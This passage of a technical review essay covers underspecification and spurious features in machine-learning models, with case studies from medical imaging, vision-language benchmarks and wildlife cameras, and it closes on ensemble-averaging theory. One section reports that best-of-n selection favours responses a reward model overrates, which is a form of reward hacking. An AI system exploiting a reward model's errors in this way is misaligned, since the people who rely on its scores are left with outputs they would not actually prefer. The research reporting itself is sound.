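The same protocol gave similar results for a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the model ten times, changing only the random starting values, and tested each version on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. AUC varied more between the ten models on the new camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 test examples came from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, so some extra variation was expected, but a test that allows for the sample sizes still gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Two of the models also had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one.

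The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Across ten retrained models, accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). If the four tests were independent, at least one p-value that small would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

Another experiment used 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, with five random seeds for each of three network designs. When the experimenters shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. A model trained without the time of day predicted just as well on ordinary data. The failure was therefore not structural, because models did not have to rely on the time of day to fit the training data.

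D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the 340-million-parameter language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. In one task, the models had to decide which person a pronoun referred to, and all 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested the models on sentences that mentioned an occupation and whose wording settled the answer. The correlation between a model's choices and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble each other, so some of the variation came from pretraining and would not appear if only one copy were fine-tuned many times.

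### Repetitions on larger language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on cognitive biases in language models, explains that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Repeating pretraining costs far more, and the studies that do it use models much smaller than the leading ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour, ran the closest repetition in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, the reward models predicted which of two chatbot responses people preferred with a mean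 accuracy of 69.2% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Using the reward models caused the distribution shift in this test. A language model wrote several responses to a prompt, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. This favours responses that the reward model overrates, so it is a harsher test than a change of camera. With 16 responses to choose from, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these differences may be near-ties, but reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses much lower scores than the model that had picked them, and this gap did not disappear at the largest model size. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs, but did not remove errors common to all five.

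*PolyPythias* (2025) extends a family of language models to ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, and finds that performance and training behaviour are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is some evidence against large differences between seeds, but stability on standard tasks is compatible with underspecification, which requires models to have equal ID scores.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the results of fine-tuning language models five times on the same data with different seeds and measuring how harmful their responses were. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. But fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, whatever the seed.

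Even ID scores sometimes differ between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on standard tasks, and accuracy on the most variable task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22). For *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), a model that answers questions about music recordings and videos, three seeds gave validation losses between 0.198 and 0.207 but test accuracies of 91.6%, 97.3% and 99.1%. Neither experiment used shifted data. Since models with nearly equal losses can have different accuracies, researchers should check equality on the measure that matters.

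### Spurious features in vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Their training data are too large for anyone to label every spurious feature, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors. They gave 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images to OpenAI's GPT-4o and collected the 11,225 it got wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers kept 194 of them. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the sun is visibly shining.

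For each of these questions, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. The 124 questions that passed make up the SpuriVerse benchmark, along with the generated pictures that contain the feature. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 15 models tested, in per cent:

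| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o scored low on the original images because the test uses questions it had already got wrong. But all 15 models did worse than random guessing on them, which can only happen if something makes the models favour wrong answers. Models from different developers therefore seem to share these errors, although a few mislabelled questions would have the same effect.

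A question can pass the 30-point filter by chance. If a feature has no effect and a model has an independent 50% chance of being right on each picture, its accuracy will still drop by at least 30 points between the two sets of ten about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one will show such a drop about 35% of the time. Of the 194 questions, 124 (64%) passed, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them, but some may not involve a spurious feature.

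Prompting GPT-4o to identify and ignore possible spurious features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on generated pictures for some of the spurious features and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on the original images but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions.

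Yang and colleagues suggest that the models depend on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. Fine-tuning may instead have taught them a new shortcut. The obvious answer was wrong in every training example, so a model could do well by learning to avoid obvious answers, which would hurt it on ordinary questions. Models trained on a mixture of both kinds of example scored 64.8% on the original images and 74.5% on ordinary questions, which fits either explanation.

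### Current models on easy questions

The models tested in SpuriVerse are now old. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier, though their geometric reasoning was still at the level of young children.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests newer vision-language models on corrupted images, much as ImageNet-C did for classifiers. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B made 62.9% as many errors on corrupted images as a reference model, Gemma-3-12B. On clean images, Qwen3-VL-30B was wrong 9.3% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 14.7%, a ratio of 63%. Its relative advantage was therefore about the same on corrupted images as on clean ones.

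Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

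Requiring several correct answers in a row lowers a model's score even if no question is harder than the others. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. The fall from about 97% to 86% therefore does not by itself show that the variants confuse the models, though it matters to anyone who needs a task done correctly every time.

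The repeated tries also add a source of variation that the retraining experiments did not have, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, while a trained ResNet-50 always gives the same answer for the same image. Each of the five best models answered correctly at least once in every group. A majority vote over several tries might remove some of their errors, but it would not help with a variant that a model gets wrong on most tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

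These scores probably understate how well the models handle easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this kind of selection by establishing, without regard to model performance, that people can solve its tasks. On its 2,876 questions, models still showed consistent weaknesses in visual tasks that people find easy.

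## Failures recorded in hospitals and other places of use

Tests of classifiers at new hospitals and field sites give some idea of how often difficult inputs occur in practice, which stress tests do not measure, but they make it harder to tell what caused a failure. Two of the cases below, both about chest X-rays, identify spurious features by experiment. The studies of sepsis, wildlife and deepfakes report only a drop in performance, sometimes with a plausible reason. The X-ray cases and the first sepsis study date from 2018 to 2021 and concern older models. The other tests are from 2025 and 2026.

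Most of the medical scores are AUCs, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and a network in Indiana 3,807. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC on held-out images:

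| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on images from one hospital system did clearly worse on images from the other. They also scored lower on the Indiana images than on images from the system they were trained on, but only 39 of the Indiana images had a pneumonia label, so those differences could be due to chance.

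The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had the largest drop, from an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined to 0.815 at Indiana. The combined score was high because it included comparisons between the two hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could rank most pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, ignoring the lungs, had an AUC of 0.861. The network scored only 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, so the drop does not mean that it read X-rays worse at Indiana.

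A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained for this purpose was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It detected the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but cropping them out would not hide the source. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

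To test whether pneumonia detectors exploit this cue, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every dataset 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at home (both pooled) | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
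| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at home. As the difference between the rates grew, the home score rose and the Indiana score fell. The fall at Indiana is less certain than the rise at home because the Indiana confidence intervals overlap, but the gap between the two scores is statistically significant in all four datasets with unequal rates. Because the researchers varied only the pneumonia rates, this is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a spurious feature.

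The failure is structural, like the one in Coloured MNIST. Knowing the hospital improves predictions on the pooled data, so averaging several networks trained on those data would not remove the error.

Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used.

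Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't rule out the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

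### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) to see what such detectors learn. They combined 408 positive images from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their second dataset combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images.

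Networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images, losing about half their advantage over guessing. Although the Spanish images all came from one region, networks trained on them also did worse on the other dataset, with an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 between trained copies for the two external scores, much smaller than the average drops of 0.23 and 0.30. Retraining was therefore unlikely to produce a copy that avoided the loss, though similar scores do not show that the copies misjudged the same patients.

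To find the cause, the researchers mapped which pixels most influenced the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. They then tested these features by editing images. When they replaced the marker in one negative image with the marker from a positive image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The reverse swap lowered the positive image's probability only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must also have relied on other features of that image. In each direction, at most four of 1,000 random patch swaps had a larger effect.

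These edits show that the networks responded to the markers, but not how much of the drop the markers account for. DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when they counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

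Some shortcuts work at the new hospital too, and an external test will not reveal those. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so even the score of 0.76 may partly reflect cues other than the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) cites a system for hip fractures that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures and very little on the X-ray itself.

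Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers built to detect particular shortcuts in a dataset. These classifiers showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

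### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model's first version on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

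The two scores measure slightly different things. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and did not count alerts that came after a clinician had acted as successes for the model. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The gap of 0.13 to 0.20 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of measurement, and the study does not separate their effects.

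A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), suggests another possible cause. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Antibiotic use is a plausible spurious feature, but the study did not test this by removing that input.

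The 2026 study mainly evaluated the second version of the model, using 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures held up. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis, so the two versions can be compared fairly.

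However, each system had fine-tuned the new model on its own past patients before using it, so the study does not show how well an unadjusted model would transfer. Even after fine-tuning, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or raise many more false alarms. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay, which was more common at Michigan and in Oregon, but they saw this pattern across only four systems and did not test it as a cause.

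The same study shows how much the scoring method matters. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once and 0.72 when they counted every prediction made during the stay. The model and patients were the same, yet the difference is as large as many of the drops that other studies attribute to a change of hospital.

### Wildlife cameras and deepfakes

The camera-trap problem that Beery and colleagues measured in 2018 still exists, but newer systems can reduce it. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The main system, DeepFaune-SSA, uses a general detector to find the animal, then a classifier trained on African species to name it from a cropped picture. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of images. Two models that find and name animals in a single step,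 trained on the same regional data, were correct in 55.6% and 54.7%.

Cropping removes most of the background, so this result fits the idea that backgrounds mislead the single-step models. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) also cites a large comparison in which cropping improved a combined measure of missed and false identifications by around 25%. But cropping may not be the reason the two-stage system transfers better, because that system has other advantages, including a detector trained on millions of images from many projects. The single-step models found no animal in about a quarter of the images, which accounts for more than half of their errors.

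The drop in these models' performance is also hard to measure. DeepFaune-SSA scored 0.995 at home on macro-F1, which averages a measure of missed and false identifications over species, so that score is not directly comparable with its accuracy of 90.1%. SpeciesNet, the fourth model in the comparison and a global one, scored 53.0%, but it named a species in only 57% of images and mostly gave a broader group in the rest. It was probably right in most of the images where it named a species.

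Many wildlife models have been tested only on data from the same source as their training data. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of British species had a precision (the share of detections that were correct) of 98.8%. The paper notes that the test images came from the same sites and cameras as the training images.

Conditions at a single camera can change as well. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) examines 22 camera traps where fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy by more than 5%. The paper attributes 16 of these cases mainly to poor image quality, and the other six, where the loss exceeded 10%, to a severe shift between the training and test images.

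Deepfakes are fake images, audio or video generated or altered with AI, and the techniques for making them keep changing. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tests detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was lower than on earlier benchmarks by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUC cannot exceed 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so the video detectors did no better than random guessing. Commercial detectors and ones fine-tuned on the new data did better, but worse than human forensic analysts.

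*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for political deepfakes. Paid detection tools did better than free ones, but all of them performed poorly. Outdated training data are a likely cause, but the fakes also differ from those in earlier benchmarks in language, subject and source. Neither paper identifies a spurious feature.

### A failure on scientific images

A model can also fail to use the best evidence in its input even when the data source has not changed. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 51 samples of prostate tissue from 14 patients. The researchers photographed each sample twice, once in infrared light at ten wavelengths and once in ordinary colour after staining it with the dye pathologists use. They cut the pictures into 9,639 tiles and trained networks to identify tiles containing a tumour. The test patients were new to the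 networks but came from the same source.

Infrared images carry more chemical information than images of stained tissue, but the networks trained on them classified only 76.4% of test tiles correctly, compared with 83.9% for stained tissue. When another network converted the infrared images into artificial stained ones, a classifier trained on the results scored 83.2%, so the lower accuracy was not due to missing information.

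Oh and colleagues trace the failure to the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features. In infrared, the average spectrum of a tile, without any information about shape, is enough to classify about 83% of the training tiles. Once a network uses this feature, most tiles provide little training signal for learning the structure of the tissue, much as a network that can identify cows by the grass around them may never learn their shape. The network fits the remaining tiles with small variations on the same feature, which do not carry over to new patients. To check this, the researchers blurred each infrared tile into a single average spectrum and retrained the networks. Test accuracy fell by less than half a point, compared with more than 20 points when they did the same for stained tissue.

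According to this account, a vision model is most at risk when a feature is easy to learn, classifies most of the training data and works fairly well on new data. The last condition makes the problem hard to fix, because suppressing the feature also removes useful evidence. Standard methods for making networks more robust added at most 4 points. Combining infrared with the artificial stained images worked better, reaching 84.7%.

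The evidence comes from only 14 patients, and the confidence intervals for the two main results overlap. The labels came from the stained images, which may have favoured networks trained on those images. Oh and colleagues also cite a study in which spatial context did help infrared models, and they suggest that study's much denser labels explain the difference.

### Limits of field evidence

When a model moves to a new hospital, the patients, equipment, procedures and labels may all change at once, and the metric used can hide how the model failed. *NeuroPlast* (2026) reports on a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, but the AUC was still 0.949, so the model mostly ranked sick patients above healthy ones. It caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged 41% of normal images, and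 a higher threshold could largely correct these false positives. The paper's skin-cancer model failed more dangerously, as the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% in Vienna to 18.6% in Barcelona.

Published records are also a poor guide to how often models fail. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* (2025) cites a review in which 81% of studies found that a radiology model did worse on external data. If moving a model made no difference, about half would find a decline by chance, so declines seem common. But only 6% to 13% of papers on AI in medical imaging include an external test, and these may not be typical. Publication bias could make the record look too bleak or too favorable, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The failure of a widely used product is probably easier to publish than a confirmation that it works, but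 Oh and colleagues argue that researchers report successes and compare them with weak baselines.

The size of the loss varies widely among published cases. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six studies, and in all of them performance was lower on external data. In one, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. In another, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) reports an average AUC loss of 0.12 on two outside datasets. By contrast, *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) describes a lung-cancer model with an AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 external slides, in line with its internal results, but only 0.772 and 0.808 at two of the smaller sites.

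Most of these studies also tested only one trained copy of each model, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of their retinal model. Without several copies, researchers cannot tell whether averaging models would have prevented any of the drop in performance at a new hospital.

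## Theory of what averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging the predictions of several models reduces their error by an amount that depends on how much the models disagree. For squared error, this relation is exact and holds on every input.

### The variance identity

The Brier score of a prediction is its squared error summed over the classes, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Write qᵢ for the probability that member i gives to some class, q̄ for the mean of these probabilities over all the members, and y for the target. Each member's error has two parts:

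qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y). The cross term vanishes when we average over the members, because their deviations from their own mean add up to zero. Summing over the classes then gives

ensemble's Brier score = members' average Brier score − variance of the members' predictions

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits Krogh and Vedelsby with proving this for regression in 1994. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) applies it to classifiers. Equation 6 in that paper has the wrong sign, which would mean that disagreement makes an ensemble worse, but the derivation in the appendix ends with the correct sign.

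Suppose two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class in a two-class problem. The first has a Brier score of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the second has 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98, so their average score is 0.50. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 0.6 and scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The difference of 0.18 is the variance of the members' predictions, since each member is 0.3 away from the mean on both classes and 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

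The variance does not depend on which class is correct. A hospital could therefore run an ensemble on its own unlabelled X-rays and calculate exactly how much lower the ensemble's Brier score is than its members' average score, but not either score itself. If all the members make the same mistake with the same confidence, the variance is zero and averaging changes nothing.

The identity compares the ensemble with its average member, so the ensemble can still do worse than its best member. In the example, the better member scores 0.02 and the ensemble scores 0.32. With two classes, the averaged probability always lies between the members' lowest and highest probabilities, so an ensemble can never beat its best member on a single input.

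Over many inputs, an ensemble can beat all of its members if different members do best on different inputs. Suppose the two members swap roles on a second input, where the first gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.9. Each member then has an average score of 0.50 and gets one input right. The ensemble gives the correct class 0.6 both times, so it gets both inputs right and has a better score of 0.32. If one member is much better than the others on nearly every input, averaging it with them does worse than using it alone. For example, the average of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks never beat the best single network on pixelated images.

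Disagreement is not worth pursuing for its own sake. If both members had given the correct class 0.6, they and the ensemble would all have scored 0.32. Moving the members apart to 0.9 and 0.3 adds 0.18 to both their average error and the variance, so the ensemble still scores 0.32. When Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small and larger networks on MNIST digits, the small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones made a better ensemble because they were better individually.

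Similarly, Wood and colleagues show that averaging probabilities never gives a higher cross-entropy loss than the members have on average. In the example, the members' losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65, and the ensemble's loss is 0.51, a gain of 0.14. This gain depends on the label. If the other class had been correct, the same predictions would have given a gain of 0.41. Unlabelled data are therefore not enough to calculate the cross-entropy gain from averaging probabilities.

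They would be enough if the combination rule instead took the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaled the results to add up to 1. This rule gives the first class 0.66 instead of 0.60, and the gain is 0.24 whichever class is correct. Ordinary averaging gains less than this if the first class is correct and more if the second is, so neither rule is always better.

### Bias, variance and covariance

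The identity applies to models that already exist. To estimate in advance how much averaging will help, we need to consider all the models a training procedure could return. For a given input and class, let f̄ be the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The bias is (f̄ − y)², the squared error of that mean prediction. The variance, v, is the average squared distance between a single run's prediction and f̄. The expected squared error of one model is the bias plus v.

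If all M members come from the same training procedure, their average has the same expected prediction as a single model, and therefore the same bias. Its variance is smaller. Squaring the average of M deviations gives M squared terms, each with expected value v, and M(M − 1) products of two different members' deviations. The expected value of such a product is the covariance, c, which is positive if two members tend to err from f̄ in the same direction. Dividing everything by M² gives

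expected error of the ensemble = bias + v/M + (1 − 1/M)c

Ueda and Nakano published this bias-variance-covariance decomposition in 1996. The covariance cannot exceed the variance, so the ensemble's expected squared error is never higher than a single model's. If ρ = c/v is the correlation between two members' deviations, the last two terms add up to v multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/M. The table gives this factor, which is the share of the original variance that remains after averaging:

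| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With a correlation of 0.6 between members, averaging five leaves 68% of a single member's variance, and no number of members can bring it below 60%. Whatever the correlation, five members achieve 80% of the possible reduction and ten achieve 90%. After the first few members, finding less correlated ones helps more than adding more of the same kind.

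How much of the error counts as bias depends on which parts of training we treat as random. Suppose that, over all possible training sets and seeds, the bias is 0.10, the variance is 0.20, and two models trained on the same data have a correlation of 0.6. One model then has an expected error of 0.30, and a very large ensemble trained on one dataset has 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.22. If we instead take the dataset as given, models that differ only in their seed are independent draws, so their covariance is zero. Averaged over datasets, the bias is now 0.22 and the variance is 0.08, and a very large ensemble removes all of that variance. The ensemble's error is 0.22 either way, but 0.12 of it counts as correlation between members in the first case and as bias in the second. Studies of deep ensembles often take the dataset as given, so models can have a low correlation between seeds and still share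 a large error.

Combining different kinds of model can reduce bias as well as variance. Wood and colleagues show that a mixed ensemble's bias equals the average bias of its members minus a term for how much their expected predictions differ. If the right probability is 0.7 and two model families predict 0.5 and 0.9 on average, each has a squared bias of 0.04 and their combination has none. If they instead predict 0.5 and 0.3, both are too low, and the combination's squared bias is 0.09, only slightly below their average of 0.10. Combining different architectures therefore reduces bias only to the extent that they err in different directions, as they might if they relied on different spurious features.

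### When combining models lowers accuracy

These results concern squared error and cross-entropy. There is no such guarantee for accuracy, as a simple vote illustrates. Suppose that five models vote on a question with two possible answers and that their errors are independent. If each model is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

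The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four or five models are right. By the same calculation, if each model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 31.7%.

A classifier's overall accuracy may be well above 50% even though most training runs get certain inputs wrong. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time on half of the inputs and 40% of the time on the other half has an accuracy of 55%. A majority vote of five such models is right 57.7% of the time. With very many models, the majority is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so accuracy falls to about 50%. The ensemble is then less accurate than a single model, even though each model is better than chance overall and the models' errors are independent on any given input.

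With more than two classes, the correct class can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other class. Forty per cent can be enough if the wrong votes are scattered, but not if they all go to the same class. The vision models that did worse than random guessing on the SpuriVerse images probably gave some of the same wrong answers, which voting would not correct.

Wood and colleagues prove that the change in accuracy from combining models always depends on the labels, whatever the combination rule, so no measure of disagreement alone can determine it. Suppose three of five models answer "cow" and two answer "camel", so the majority vote is "cow". If the animal is a cow, voting lowers the error rate from the members' average of 40% to zero. If it is a camel, voting raises the error rate from 60% to 100%.

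Prediction averaging can also lower accuracy while improving the Brier score. In the earlier example of three models and one photograph, the models gave "cow" probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05, and the mean was 0.40. If the animal is a cow, two of the three models are right and the ensemble is wrong. Yet the ensemble's Brier score is 0.72, better than the members' average of 0.84, because the ensemble is much less confident in the wrong answer than the third model was. This helps someone who acts on the probabilities, but not someone who only needs the right class.

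### How distribution shift changes bias and variance

If averaging reduces variance but not bias, how much it helps on new data depends on which of the two the change in distribution increases. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that covariate shift mainly increases variance and correlation shift increases bias. They derive this for squared error, noise-free labels, and averaged models that all come from the same distribution of training runs.

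For the bias, they also assume that the mean prediction over runs is nearly right on every input that can occur in the training source. The bias on a new source then has two main parts. The first, which they call correlation shift, is the average squared difference between the two sources' labelling rules on inputs that can occur in both. The second, which they call support mismatch, is the squared error of the mean prediction on inputs that cannot occur in the training source. Averaging more runs reduces neither part.

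We can calculate the correlation-shift part for Coloured MNIST. Its labels are noisy, but with squared error the noise only adds a constant, so we can use the probability of label 1 in place of a fixed labelling rule. If an image's shape and colour both indicate label 1, the probability of that label is 0.94 in the pooled training data and 0.25 in the test data. If the shape indicates 0 and the colour indicates 1, the probability of label 1 is 0.65 in training and 0.04 in the test. Weighting each kind of image by how common it is in the test gives an average squared difference of 0.41 between the training and test probabilities. Answering 0.5 every time would give only 0.17. Networks that had learned the training probabilities perfectly would all have the same bias of 0.41, and averaging them would not reduce it.

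The result for variance applies to very wide networks whose training barely changes their weights. Such a network has a kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how strongly learning about one input affects the prediction for another. Ramé and colleagues assume that K(x, x) has the same value, λ, for every training input and that different training inputs have almost no effect on each other. The variance at a new input x is then approximately

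var(x) = K(x, x) − (1/λ) Σ K(x, xₛ)²

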